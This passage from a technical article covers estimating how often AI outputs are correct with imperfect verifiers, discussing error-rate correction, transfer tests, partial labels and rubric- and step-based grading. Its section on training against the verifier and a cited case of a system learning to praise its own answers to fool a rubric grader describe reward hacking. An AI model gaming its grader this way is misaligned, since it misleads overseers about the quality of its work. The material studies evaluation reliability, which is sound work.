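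Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. On biology, this would have given a clear warning, since the 95% interval for the difference was −0.51 to −0.19 with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. On mathematics, the intervals included zero for both judges, but borrowing still failed. The two models were practically tied, yet the corrected comparisons put Gemma 3 behind by 9 and 6 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. A small difference in J is therefore necessary for borrowing error rates, but not sufficient.

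Labels on both models' answers helped. With them, PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead on biology under both judges, though the estimated lead of 13 to 15 points was too large. Measuring the difference in J also requires labels on both models, so a developer who can run this check has already done most of the labeling that borrowing was meant to avoid. The check is impossible for outputs that nobody can label.

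These results come from two fairly small models and a multiple-choice benchmark, and they compare the models with each other rather than easy outputs with hard ones. They still show that verdicts can depend on much more than correctness, even when the questions are identical.

### Training against the verifier

The Rogan-Gladen correction seemed most useful to a developer who labelled 400 solutions last spring and has since improved the model. If the developer improved it by using the verifier's verdicts as rewards, the verifier's old error rates are probably out of date.

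Suppose that the prompts and the verifier stay the same, that any given solution always gets the same verdict, and that training makes each accepted solution five times as likely relative to each rejected one. Applied to the original table of 400 solutions, this gives:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 62% | 78% |
| Verifier accepts | 71% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
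| False accept rate | 32% | 70% |
| Youden's J | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Training improved the system, but it also removed most of the wrong solutions that the verifier could catch and favoured those it could not, so the false accept rate more than doubled. With last spring's labels, prediction-powered inference would estimate that 83% of solutions were correct and Rogan-Gladen would estimate 96%, when the true share was 78%.

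This calculation accounts only for changes in how often the system writes solutions it could already write. If training also introduces new kinds of flaws, the old labels contain no information about how the verifier handles them.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) separate this problem from a change in the prompts by having five language model configurations answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used one configuration's answers to learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into a trusted grader's, then applied the conversion to the other four. The conversion worked for a near-copy of the first configuration, a premium model and a configuration with a reworked prompt. For the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful, the converted scores were 0.31 too high on average.

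GPT-5 was the trusted grader, so the experiment measured agreement between models, not agreement with experts. The unhelpful configuration was also an artificial extreme rather than a result of training against the judge. The experiment confirms that a correction can fail on the same prompts when only the answers change. It does not show how quickly this happens during training, which is a reason to periodically collect new labels on the current model's outputs.

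### Two tests for transfer

Landesberg and Narayan propose a check on whether a correction has transferred to new outputs. The developer uses the trusted set to turn each verdict into a predicted chance that the output is correct. In the physics example, this is 83% for an accepted solution (236 of 284) and 10% for a rejected one (12 of 116). Experts then label a small random sample of the new outputs, and the developer averages the residuals (the expert label minus the prediction). If the correction has transferred, the average should be close to zero.

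The predictions for the 4,000 hard solutions average 60%, but only 30% of the solutions are right, so the mean residual is about −30 points. About 20 labels would be enough to detect a failure that large four times out of five. When the test fails, Landesberg and Narayan advise the developer to learn a new correction from labels on the new outputs or to make no claim about their overall quality.

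Detecting a 5-point error with the same reliability would take many more labels, roughly 400. With 20 labels, a correction that was off by 10 points would pass more than three-quarters of the time, so a developer who reports a pass should also report the smallest error the test could reliably have caught.

Afrin and Shihab offer a stricter test that holds for any sample size. It gives a lower limit on the calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted chance of being right and the share that really is right among outputs with that prediction:

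calibration error ≥ accuracy gap − shift in mean prediction − mean error on the labelled group − sampling allowance

All differences are absolute values. In the example, the accuracy gap between the labellable and the hard solutions is 32 points, the mean prediction shifts by about 2 points, and the mean error on the labelled group is zero. Ignoring sampling error, the calibration error must therefore be at least about 30 points. If this lower bound exceeds the developer's tolerance after subtracting the sampling allowance, the developer can reject the correction with a stated level of confidence.

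The allowance is the weak point. It equals 4ε for the labelled group plus 2ε for the new one, where

ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labels in the group, K is the number of corrections under test and δ is the accepted chance of error. With one correction, 400 labels and δ at 5%, the labelled group alone contributes an allowance of 32 points. This is more than the 30-point failure, so the failure cannot be certified no matter how many hard solutions a specialist labels. Certifying that the error exceeds 10 points would take about 2,240 labels in each group.

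Afrin and Shihab found the same weakness. In simulations where they knew the truth, the test detected none of the failures with 256 labels per task and 13% of them with 1,024. With the 16 labels per task that their real data allowed, it never rejected anything. Those 16 labels were more useful for fitting a new correction. A correction curve fitted on the original task made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers, and refitting the same kind of curve on 16 labels from the new task reduced this to 12%.

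Passing either test does not prove transfer. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a verifier gives half of the outputs a 25% chance of being right and the other half 75%. These figures are accurate on the original task but reversed on the new one, where the outputs with the higher score are right only 25% of the time. On each task, half of all outputs are right, so the accuracy gap is zero. The mean residual is also zero, so the verifier would pass both tests despite the reversal. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for each tenth of the scores, which would expose this particular reversal but requires more labels.

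Both tests also need expert labels on the outputs being tested, so a developer with no labels for the 4,000 hard solutions can't run either one. Running them on the hardest solutions the physicists can still label is worthwhile, but a pass would apply only to those solutions.

### How many labels a verifier can save

Even if experts can label every output, a verifier can replace only some of their work. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate the most it can replace. They assume that each output is right or wrong, that the verifier accepts or rejects it, and that the developer has a random sample of expert labels and any number of verifier verdicts. They consider only estimators that are unbiased whatever the verifier's error rates.

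The best possible saving then depends on ρ, the correlation between labels and verdicts:

saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of two means that 400 labels with the verifier are as good as 800 without it. In the original physics example, ρ² is 0.46, so the factor cannot exceed 1.86 even with an unlimited pool of verdicts. On the 4,000 hard solutions, ρ² would be only 0.14, so the verifier would save about one label in seven if a specialist could label those solutions.

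The main theorem covers a verifier that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most one half, and the saving factor is at most two.

To see why, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of outputs and a verifier misjudges 10% of them. If the verifier rejects every wrong output, all its mistakes are false rejects, so it rejects the 10% of outputs that are wrong and an equal number that are right. If it rejects only half of the wrong outputs, it falsely accepts 5% of all outputs and falsely rejects another 5%, which again equals the share it correctly rejects. Either way, a rejected output is as likely to be right as wrong. The first verifier is more informative, and its saving factor is 1.8. If a verifier makes more mistakes than the model, its rejections are even less reliable.

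High agreement with experts does not remove the limit. If a verifier agrees with experts on 95% of outputs but the model it judges is right on 96%, the verifier can at best halve the number of labels needed. This is a problem for anyone who uses an older model to judge a newer and better one.

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and it was often well below two, particularly on MMLU. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current verifiers may save a different amount, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of models.

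A verifier can further reduce the number of expert labels needed when checking is much easier than solving, or when there is enough data to train a specialised checker. If it makes only a fraction of the model's mistakes, the upper limit on the reduction rises to a factor of two divided by that fraction, so a verifier with one tenth as many mistakes could in principle reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of 20. Graded scores help a little, because scores of 55% for one answer and 99% for another carry more information than two acceptances. Sampling separately from easy and hard groups can also help, though for the strongest models Dorner and colleagues rarely saw the verifier improve on grouping alone by more than a factor of two.

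The theorem does not cover error rates measured on other outputs, because the estimate is then unbiased only if those rates also hold for the new ones. Rogan-Gladen can therefore appear to need no new labels, but using it this way risks errors like the 28-point error on the hard physics solutions.

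## Using labels that say only part of the answer

Experts who cannot judge a whole output may still know something definite about it. A label confirming that one step is sound is little evidence about the whole output until somebody has checked the other steps. But a specialist in superconductivity can rule it out as the explanation for a measurement without knowing the right explanation, and somebody who cannot follow all of a derivation may still find a fatal error in it. Both findings bear directly on the whole output, so a developer can use them to estimate how many outputs are right and how often the verifier is wrong.

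### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out options

A complementary label marks one option of a multiple-choice question as wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from these labels alone.

Suppose a system answers 400 physics problems, each asking which of four effects explains a measurement. For each problem, the developer has one complementary label, which rules out one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. The developer then counts the problems where the system chose the ruled-out option.

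A right answer is never a hit. A wrong answer is a hit one time in three, because the label is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. With K options and a system of accuracy A, this gives:

hit rate = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × hit rate

With 27 hits, the hit rate is 6.75% and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.0675, or 79.75%. Multiplying by three also triples the standard error, from 1.25 points to 3.8. Full labels on the same 400 problems would give a standard error of 2.0 points. To match that precision, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels as full labels, which is about 3.5 times as many here and 11 times as many with ten options. Yin and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds at any sample size, but it is much looser, at about 19 points either way with 95% confidence in this example.

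The hits also give an estimate of how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepted 9 of the 27. Each hit stands for three wrong answers whether or not the verifier accepted it, so the factor of three cancels and the estimated false accept rate is 9/27, or 33%. If the verifier accepted 300 of the 400 answers, about 27 of those (9 × 3) were wrong and 273 were right. About 319 of the 400 answers were right, so the verifier's sensitivity is about 273/319, or 86%. The false accept rate is estimated from only 27 hits, so its standard error is large, at 9 percentage points.

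### Collecting the labels

Yin and colleagues assume that each option has its own specialist. For each problem, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A "no" is a complementary label, while a "yes" is a full label. With four options, the reply is "yes" a quarter of the time, so a developer who collects 400 "no" replies would also get about 133 "yes" replies.

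The developer can combine the estimates from the two kinds of label by weighting each according to its precision. The 133 confirmations alone give a standard error of 3.5 points, slightly lower than the 400 rejections give, so they get 54% of the weight. The combined standard error is 2.6 points. Estimating the weights from the same labels introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood version, which finds the accuracy that makes both sets of counts most probable. In large samples, the two methods give nearly the same estimate.

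They tested the estimators on benchmarks with known answers, using a program rather than experts to generate the complementary labels from the answer key. The table gives the estimated accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged over three runs, with the standard error in brackets. The first two estimates use 300 labels each, or 120 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined estimate adds K − 1 complementary labels for every full one.

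| Benchmark | Options | Full labels | Complementary labels | Combined | Every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) | 78.0% |
| MedQA-USMLE (medical exams) | 4 | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) | 92.7% |
| GPQA | 4 | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) | 59.5% |

The method did worst on a task that involved identifying a company's industry from its financial report. With 16 industries and an accuracy of about 20%, the standard error from complementary labels was 16 percentage points, even with 15 of them for every full label. Because a program did the naming at random, these results confirm the arithmetic for random naming but are no evidence of how real specialists would behave.

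Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide two programs that search for better agent designs. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, the team reported whichever of two versions of the score worked better, so the results may be overstated.

If every option really has a specialist who can confirm or reject it, a developer with only one system to evaluate can simply ask the relevant specialist whether the option the system chose is right. With 533 such questions, the standard error would be 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 if the developer asked about random options. Asking about random options makes more sense when the developer wants to collect labels once and reuse them for every later system.

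### When the ruled-out option is not random

The formula fails if experts choose which option to rule out. They will tend to pick an obviously wrong one, which a strong system rarely chooses even if it is often wrong, so the accuracy estimate is too high.

Let g be the chance that a wrong answer is a hit. The hit rate is (1 − A) × g, so:

A = 1 − hit rate / g

If the naming is random, g equals 1/(K − 1). Suppose instead that each physics problem has one tempting wrong option and two implausible ones, and 90% of the system's wrong answers are the tempting option, with 5% for each implausible one. The table shows the true accuracy that would produce 27 hits in 400, depending on how often experts rule out the tempting option.

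| Experts rule out the tempting option | Chance that a wrong answer is a hit (g) | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 33% of the time (random) | 33% | 79.75% |
| 20% | 22% | 69% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 27% |
| Always | 90% | 92.5% |

The formula gives 79.75%, with a standard error of 3.8 points, in every row. The last row shows the opposite mistake, which a developer would make by asking experts for the most plausible wrong option.

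Language models concentrate their errors on tempting options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports substantial agreement on wrong answers, in a benchmark where choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce agreement one third of the time. More accurate models agreed more, so the bias may well grow as systems improve.

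People also pick some wrong options more often than others. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed crowd workers an image with four randomly drawn labels and asked them to select any incorrect one. For pictures of vehicles, they tended to choose animals. In another set of images, they preferred easily recognised items such as "pizza" to less familiar ones such as "cardigan". The task was simple and done by crowd workers, but an expert who wants to be certain has the same reason to reject the option furthest from the truth.

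Between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels that Wang and colleagues collected ruled out the correct answer. These mistakes lower the accuracy estimate because, with K options, each right answer that a label rules out counts as K − 1 wrong ones. If a share e of the labels are mistaken and the system's accuracy, A, is the same on those problems as on the rest, the estimate is too low by e × (KA − 1). For e = 4% and A = 80%, that is 9 percentage points with four options and 28 with ten. Letting experts stick to obviously wrong options would reduce these mistakes but make their choice of which wrong option to name less random.

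Yin and colleagues choose the option at random before asking, which prevents experts from picking the easy ones. This protects the estimate only if the experts answer every question. Suppose they always rule out the two implausible effects but answer "cannot judge" for seven of every nine tempting ones. The tempting option then makes up only 10% of their labels, and a system with 50% accuracy again appears to reach 80%. A developer should still allow "cannot judge", but can make a second, cautious estimate that counts a hit whenever an expert declined to rule on the option the system chose, and leaves out the other declined questions. Apart from sampling error and mistaken rejections, this gives a lower limit on accuracy.

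Labels that name a wrong answer can still be useful if they are biased in a known way. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), deliberately restricting the choice of wrong labels raised the accuracy of a 100-class image classifier from 6% to 46%. Researchers in complementary-label learning commonly estimate the bias from two to five correctly labelled examples per class, which works because a class such as "cat" means the same thing for every image. The developer would have to estimate g instead, because option B means something different in every physics problem.

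Estimating g takes many full labels. If the developer had full labels for 60 wrong answers and 8 of those were hits, the 95% interval for g would be 7% to 24%. The 27 hits would then be compatible with any accuracy from about 2% to 72%. The estimate would also have to transfer from problems that experts can fully label to problems they cannot.

### Answers without options

Free text has no list of wrong options, so the developer cannot calculate g. A cardiologist who says "this is not a heart condition" rules out hundreds of diagnoses, but nobody knows what share of a system's wrong diagnoses are among them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may be ill-defined for open-ended problems.

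They suggest turning some of these problems into a choice among options. When a large service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs. If exactly one component contains the fault, the components can serve as the options, and the developer can measure how often the system names the right one. Naming the component is easier than finding the bug. It is easier still if the developer shows the system the list, because the system then only has to recognise the answer.

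Without such a list, an expert can still search the output for a fatal error. Finding a real one shows that the output is wrong, but if the expert finds none, the output may be right or the expert may have missed something. A label like this is one-sided, meaning that only one of its values settles whether the output is correct.

### What one-sided labels can measure

In the physics example, the two physicists could not judge 4,000 long derivations, 30% of which were right. Suppose one of them checks a random 200 for fatal errors, finds real ones in 70, and misses them in another 70. The developer then knows that 70 solutions are wrong but, among the other 130, cannot tell the 70 with missed errors from the 60 that are right.

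| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| None found, solution wrong | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| None found, solution right | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Total | 137 | 63 | 200 |

At least 35% of these solutions are wrong, which lowers the upper bound on the share of right solutions in the whole pool of 10,000 from 77.2% to 63.2%, before accounting for sampling error. The lower bound stays at 37.2%, because failing to find an error in a solution doesn't show that it is right. The labels also show that at least 28 (20%) of the 137 accepted solutions are wrong.

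Labels of "error found" can help estimate the false accept rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepted 28 of the 70 solutions with a known error, or 40%. Its true false accept rate is higher, at 57% (80 of 140), because it accepts errors the physicist missed more often than errors the physicist found. If the developer can assume that errors experts miss are at least as hard for the verifier to catch as errors experts find, 40% is a lower limit on the false accept rate, ignoring sampling error. The assumption could fail for a program that catches algebraic slips no reader would notice.

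The false reject rate is the share of right outputs that the verifier rejects, but a label of "none found" does not establish that an output is right. If the developer treated all 130 solutions with that label as right, the verifier would appear to reject 16% of right solutions, when it really rejects 5%. A verifier that caught more of the errors the physicist missed would appear to reject even more. To measure the false reject rate, the developer needs labels that reliably identify right outputs, even if they can't identify wrong ones. For example, a successful replication confirms a result, though a failed one could have many causes.

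A second physicist can help by searching the same 200 solutions independently. Suppose this physicist also finds 70 wrong solutions, 49 of which the first had already caught. Together they have shown that 91 solutions are wrong, so at most 54.5% are right. The developer could also estimate how many errors both missed, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. The second physicist caught 49 of the first one's 70, a catch rate of 70%, which would imply 100 wrong solutions in total. The true number is 140, and the estimate is too low because both physicists catch the easy errors, which increases their overlap.

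### Putting limits on the verifier's error rates

A lower limit on the false accept rate is less than a measurement, but a developer can still use it. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, introduce a method that takes such limits as input. It estimates the share of right outputs (A), the verifier's sensitivity (s) and its false accept rate (f) together, by choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. In this example's terms, it maximises:

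log-likelihood = n(right, accepted) × log(As) + n(right, rejected) × log(A(1 − s)) + n(wrong, accepted) × log((1 − A)f) + n(wrong, rejected) × log((1 − A)(1 − f)) + N(accepted) × log(a) + N(rejected) × log(1 − a)

Here n is the number of outputs in the trusted set, N is the number in the unlabelled pool, and a = As + (1 − A)f is the acceptance rate implied by A, s and f. The method searches only over values of s and f within the stated limits. Without those limits, it is about as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

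Shen and colleagues allow limits from outside evidence, but in their experiments they derived the limits from the trusted set, as 75% intervals for each error rate. They tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot answers, with small open models as the systems under test. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, as much as roughly 10% more labels would. Grouping outputs by the verifier's confidence and setting limits for each group increased the reduction to 30% in the best case. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

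When outputs have no full labels, the first four terms disappear, leaving only one acceptance rate to determine three unknowns (s, f and A). Each pair of s and f within the limits gives its own estimate of A, equal to the one from the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The verifier accepts 68.5% of the hard physics solutions. If the developer can defend a sensitivity between 90% and 98% and a false accept rate between 45% and 65%, then between 11% and 52% of these solutions are right. The share of right solutions in the whole pool is then between 41% and 58%, compared with 37% to 77% with no assumption. Every value in the range fits the verdicts equally well, so if software returns a single best estimate, its choice within the range depends on something other than the data, such as where its search began. The developer should therefore report the range.

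One-sided labels can supply one of these limits. The physicist's search suggested a false accept rate of at least 40%. If sensitivity is still 95.2%, at most 52% of the hard solutions and 58% of the whole pool are right. The 58% upper bound is tighter than the 63.2% from the errors alone, but it depends on sensitivity being unchanged and on the assumption about which flaws are hard.

### When the limits are wrong

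Shen and colleagues work out the damage for the simplest case, in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. If the values are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data does not remove the bias. For small mistakes and a large sample, their result is equivalent to Fiedler's formula for borrowed error rates multiplied by a factor below one:

factor = Nρ² / (n + Nρ²)

n is the size of the trusted set, N is the size of the pool, and ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts. The full labels pull the estimate back towards the truth, but a large pool outweighs them. In the original physics example, with 400 labels, 10,000 verdicts and a ρ² of 0.46, the factor is 0.92.

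Suppose the developer in that example uses fixed values for both error rates, setting the false accept rate 5 points too low and the sensitivity correctly. The estimated share of right solutions is then 2.7 points too high. Its standard error falls from 1.8 points to 0.7 because the method no longer estimates the error rates, so the 95% interval would usually miss the true share. Fixing the false accept rate improves the estimate only if the chosen value is within about 3 points of the true one. The 400 labels already give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 3.8 points, so outside evidence has to be more accurate than that to be worth using as a fixed value.

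Intervals are safer than single values if they contain the true value. Shen and colleagues have not proved how much safer, and their analysis does not cover limits derived from the same labels that enter the likelihood. When a group has full labels, a developer can at least check whether the estimated false accept rate ends up exactly at its limit. If it does, the value that best fits the data may lie outside the interval.

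The hard solutions give almost no such warning. Limits of 25% and 40%, set around the false accept rate measured on the easier solutions, would fit the verdicts but put the estimate for the whole pool between 58% and 62%, above the true share of 49.2%.

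## Splitting a judgement into checks that experts can label

Labels on every step of a forty-page derivation are much stronger evidence than a single label on the whole derivation. A developer can therefore break each output, or the requirements of the task, into checks small enough for an expert to answer yes or no. Experts label a random sample of the checks, and the developer measures the verifier's errors on that sample. The verifier then answers the remaining checks, and a fixed rule combines its answers into a verdict on each output.

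Suppose each of the 4,000 hard derivations in the physics example has 40 steps, and a physicist can label almost any step when told which earlier results it may use. Nobody has to follow the whole argument, so different specialists can label different steps.

The developer should spread the sample over many outputs, because a verifier's errors within one output tend to go together. This multiplies the variance of a measured error rate by:

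1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of labelled checks per output and r is the correlation between the verifier's errors on two checks from the same output. If r is 0.1, labelling all 40 steps of ten derivations produces 400 labels but only as much information as about 82 independent ones. Labelling one step from each of 400 derivations avoids this loss, but the developer then cannot measure how the errors cluster.

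Flawed steps may also be rare. If 70% of the derivations are wrong and each wrong one has one flawed step, a random sample of 400 steps will include about 7 flawed ones. The developer can sample more heavily from the steps that the verifier rejected and weight the labels to compensate, but the flawed steps that the verifier passed are harder to find. If the verifier passes 98% of sound steps and 20% of flawed ones, only about 1 in 276 of the steps it passes is flawed.

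### Splitting by criterion

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good output should meet. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade AI agents that tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. For each paper, the OpenAI team wrote a tree of requirements with one of its original authors. The top requirement was a statement such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced". They divided it into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes.

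The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these small checks, called leaves. Some test whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. A verifier passes or fails each leaf, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The design assumes that an attempt that satisfies all the children also satisfies the parent.

To test their verifiers, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand, leaf by leaf. A verifier based on o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.49. F1 combines the share of the verifier's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. The verifier cost about $66 per paper. The team said it was less accurate than an expert and called for tests with submissions designed to fool it. Five papers are also too few to show much about how accuracy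 varies from one paper to the next.

*PaperBench* also provides evidence that passing one kind of check may only weakly predict passing the others. A cheaper version of the benchmark graded only whether the code looked correct. The scores of OpenAI's o1 model on this version had a correlation of just 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark, which also ran the code and examined the results.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) extended rubric grading to physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each of 80 tasks, an expert wrote 15 to 60 criteria and marked three AI-written reports against them, which produced 7,347 labelled report-criterion pairs. Two more experts in the same field relabelled 1,127 of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.912. For yes-or-no labels, this means that two experts disagreed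 on at most about 4.4% of the pairs.

Even so, experts may rarely agree on a whole report. Reports have about 31 criteria on average. If two experts disagreed on 4.4% of criteria, and disagreements on different criteria were independent, they would agree on every criterion for only about a quarter of reports.

Verifiers did much worse than the experts on individual criteria. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 79.2 out of 100. It scored 87.3 in physics but 70.2 in chemistry. The team chose a cheaper verifier, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 78.7 overall. The total scores it gave the three AI systems were still within 0.7 to 1.3 points of those based on human labels.

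False passes and false fails partly cancel in these totals, so this verifier may be good enough for comparing systems but not for telling a client whether a particular report contains a serious mistake. The agreement is probably also somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the verifier's settings by comparing its answers with human labels from the same dataset.

### Combining steps into a whole

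Rubric criteria come from the task, so the developer can reuse them for every output, but each new proof or derivation needs its own list of steps. A report can meet 90% of its criteria and still be useful, but one false step can invalidate a proof, so the verifier usually accepts a proof or derivation only if every step passes.

Suppose a verifier passes each sound step with probability s, and its errors are independent. It then accepts a sound derivation of n steps with probability sⁿ:

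| Sound steps passed | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A verifier that is right about 98% of sound steps therefore rejects more than half of sound 40-step derivations. The uncertainty also grows with the number of steps. If the 98% comes from 8 mistakes on 400 sound steps, its 95% interval is roughly 96.1% to 99.1%, which gives an interval of roughly 20% to 70% for the share of sound 40-step derivations accepted.

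To show with 95% confidence that the verifier accepts at least 90% of sound 40-step derivations, the developer would need about 1,140 labelled sound steps with no false rejections. A direct test would require the verifier to accept 29 whole derivations without a mistake, and these contain about the same number of steps. Splitting therefore doesn't reduce the total labelling needed for this claim, but it lets people who could not judge any of the 29 derivations as wholes do the labelling.

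For a derivation with k flawed steps, the false accept rate is:

false accept rate of the whole = fᵏ × sⁿ⁻ᵏ

The verifier accepts a flawed step at rate f and a sound step at rate s. If f is 20% and s is 98%, it accepts 9% of derivations that contain one flawed step. Its Youden's J is 0.78 for single steps but 0.35 for whole derivations, mainly because it rejects so many sound derivations.

Allowing a few rejected steps makes the verifier worse at distinguishing sound derivations from flawed ones. If it accepts any derivation with no more than two rejected steps, it accepts 95% of sound derivations but also 84% of those with one flawed step, and Youden's J (the difference between these rates) falls to 0.11. A pass mark on a rubric has the same weakness when one criterion matters more than all the others combined.

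Asking experts about the rejected steps works better, because they can answer these questions. In 400 of the hard derivations, the verifier would reject about 540 of the 16,000 steps. If experts correctly overturned every false rejection, the combined process would accept all the sound derivations and 20% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.8. Those false accepts would come from flawed steps that the verifier passed and no expert saw.

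### When errors cluster

Multiplying the pass rates of individual steps gives the acceptance rate for whole derivations only if errors are independent. Suppose a verifier rejects one step in five in the 10% of sound 40-step derivations that use unfamiliar notation, and makes no mistakes in the rest. It still passes 98% of sound steps overall, but it accepts 90% of sound derivations instead of the 45% given by multiplication. Depending on how the errors are distributed, a verifier that passes 98% of sound steps could accept anywhere from 20% to 98% of sound 40-step derivations.

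Clustered errors can also make a verifier more likely to miss every flaw in a derivation. If a wrong derivation has three flawed steps and the verifier passes each with an independent probability of 20%, it passes all three less than 1% of the time. But if all three steps rest on the same misconception, and the verifier passes either all of them or none, it passes all three 20% of the time.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides data on both individual steps and whole solutions. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and a solution counted as sound only if every step was sound. The work took more than 500 hours and included three rounds of review. The mathematicians could consult official solutions, which a developer with a new research result would not have.

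The table compares the share of sound solutions that four verifiers accepted with the share expected if errors were independent and every solution had the average length of 9.3 steps.

| Verifier | Sound steps passed | Sound solutions accepted, if independent | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed steps passed | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 58% | 86% | 21% | 6% |
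| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 31% | 81% | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 79% | 98% | 56% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 85% | 98% | 86% | 80% |

All four accepted more of the sound solutions than they would have if their errors on different steps were independent. Errors may cluster in particular solutions, but sound steps may also be easier to recognise in a fully sound solution than in a flawed one, and differences in solution length may contribute. GPT-5 accepted 86% of the sound solutions. There were only 42 of these, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 95%, which still excludes the 58% predicted from its step results.

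GPT-5 passed a fifth of the flawed steps but accepted only 6% of the flawed solutions. A verifier needs to reject only one step to reject a solution, and the flawed solutions had about five flawed steps each, partly because Pandit and colleagues also counted a step as flawed if it relied on an earlier mistake. An expert who labels a few steps at random, taking the earlier results as given, would label many of those steps sound.

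GPT-5 also rejected some flawed solutions for the wrong reason. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it rejected was the first flawed step in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it either objected to a sound step or missed the original mistake and rejected a later step. Whole-solution accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters when a developer sends the verifier's objections back to the system for repair.

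### Faults outside the checks

A verifier that gets every check right can still accept a wrong output if the checks leave something out. A rubric can omit a requirement, and a list of steps contains only what the system wrote, so a missing case has no step to label. *Hard2Verify* instructed mathematicians to mark the last step of a proof as incorrect if the proof overlooked a case at the top level. They could spot the omission because they had read the whole proof. An expert who saw only the last step and its premises would have had no reason to reject it.

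A derivation can also fail when two steps are sound but the link between them is false. Suppose step 12 proves a formula for small oscillations, and step 30 applies it to large ones. Each step may look sound by itself. A 40-step derivation has 780 pairs of steps, any of which could be linked, so checking the steps one at a time leaves many possible mismatches unexamined unless each step states what it relies on.

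A proof can also be sound but prove the wrong statement, for example by adding an assumption that makes the problem easier. Verifiers that never receive the task are especially likely to miss this error. Wang and colleagues gave their *ProfBench* verifiers only the report and one criterion at a time, because they had written the criteria to stand alone. A verifier with this input cannot detect that a report answers the wrong question unless a criterion covers it.

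Missing criteria become more serious when a developer trains a system on rubric scores. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a case from earlier work in which a system learned to praise its own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". This often fooled the verifier, and the rubric had no criterion against it. They prove a limit on how far missing criteria can distort a training update:

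distortion ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × total weight of the missing criteria

The square-root term measures how much the probabilities of the system's answers change when its parameters change. If the missing criteria have little weight, the distortion must be small, but the developer doesn't know that weight. The proof also depends on the verifier marking each criterion correctly.

Rezaei and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model compare answers during training and propose new criteria for the differences it found. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. However, no expert checks the new criteria during training, so a fault that the language model also overlooks can remain.

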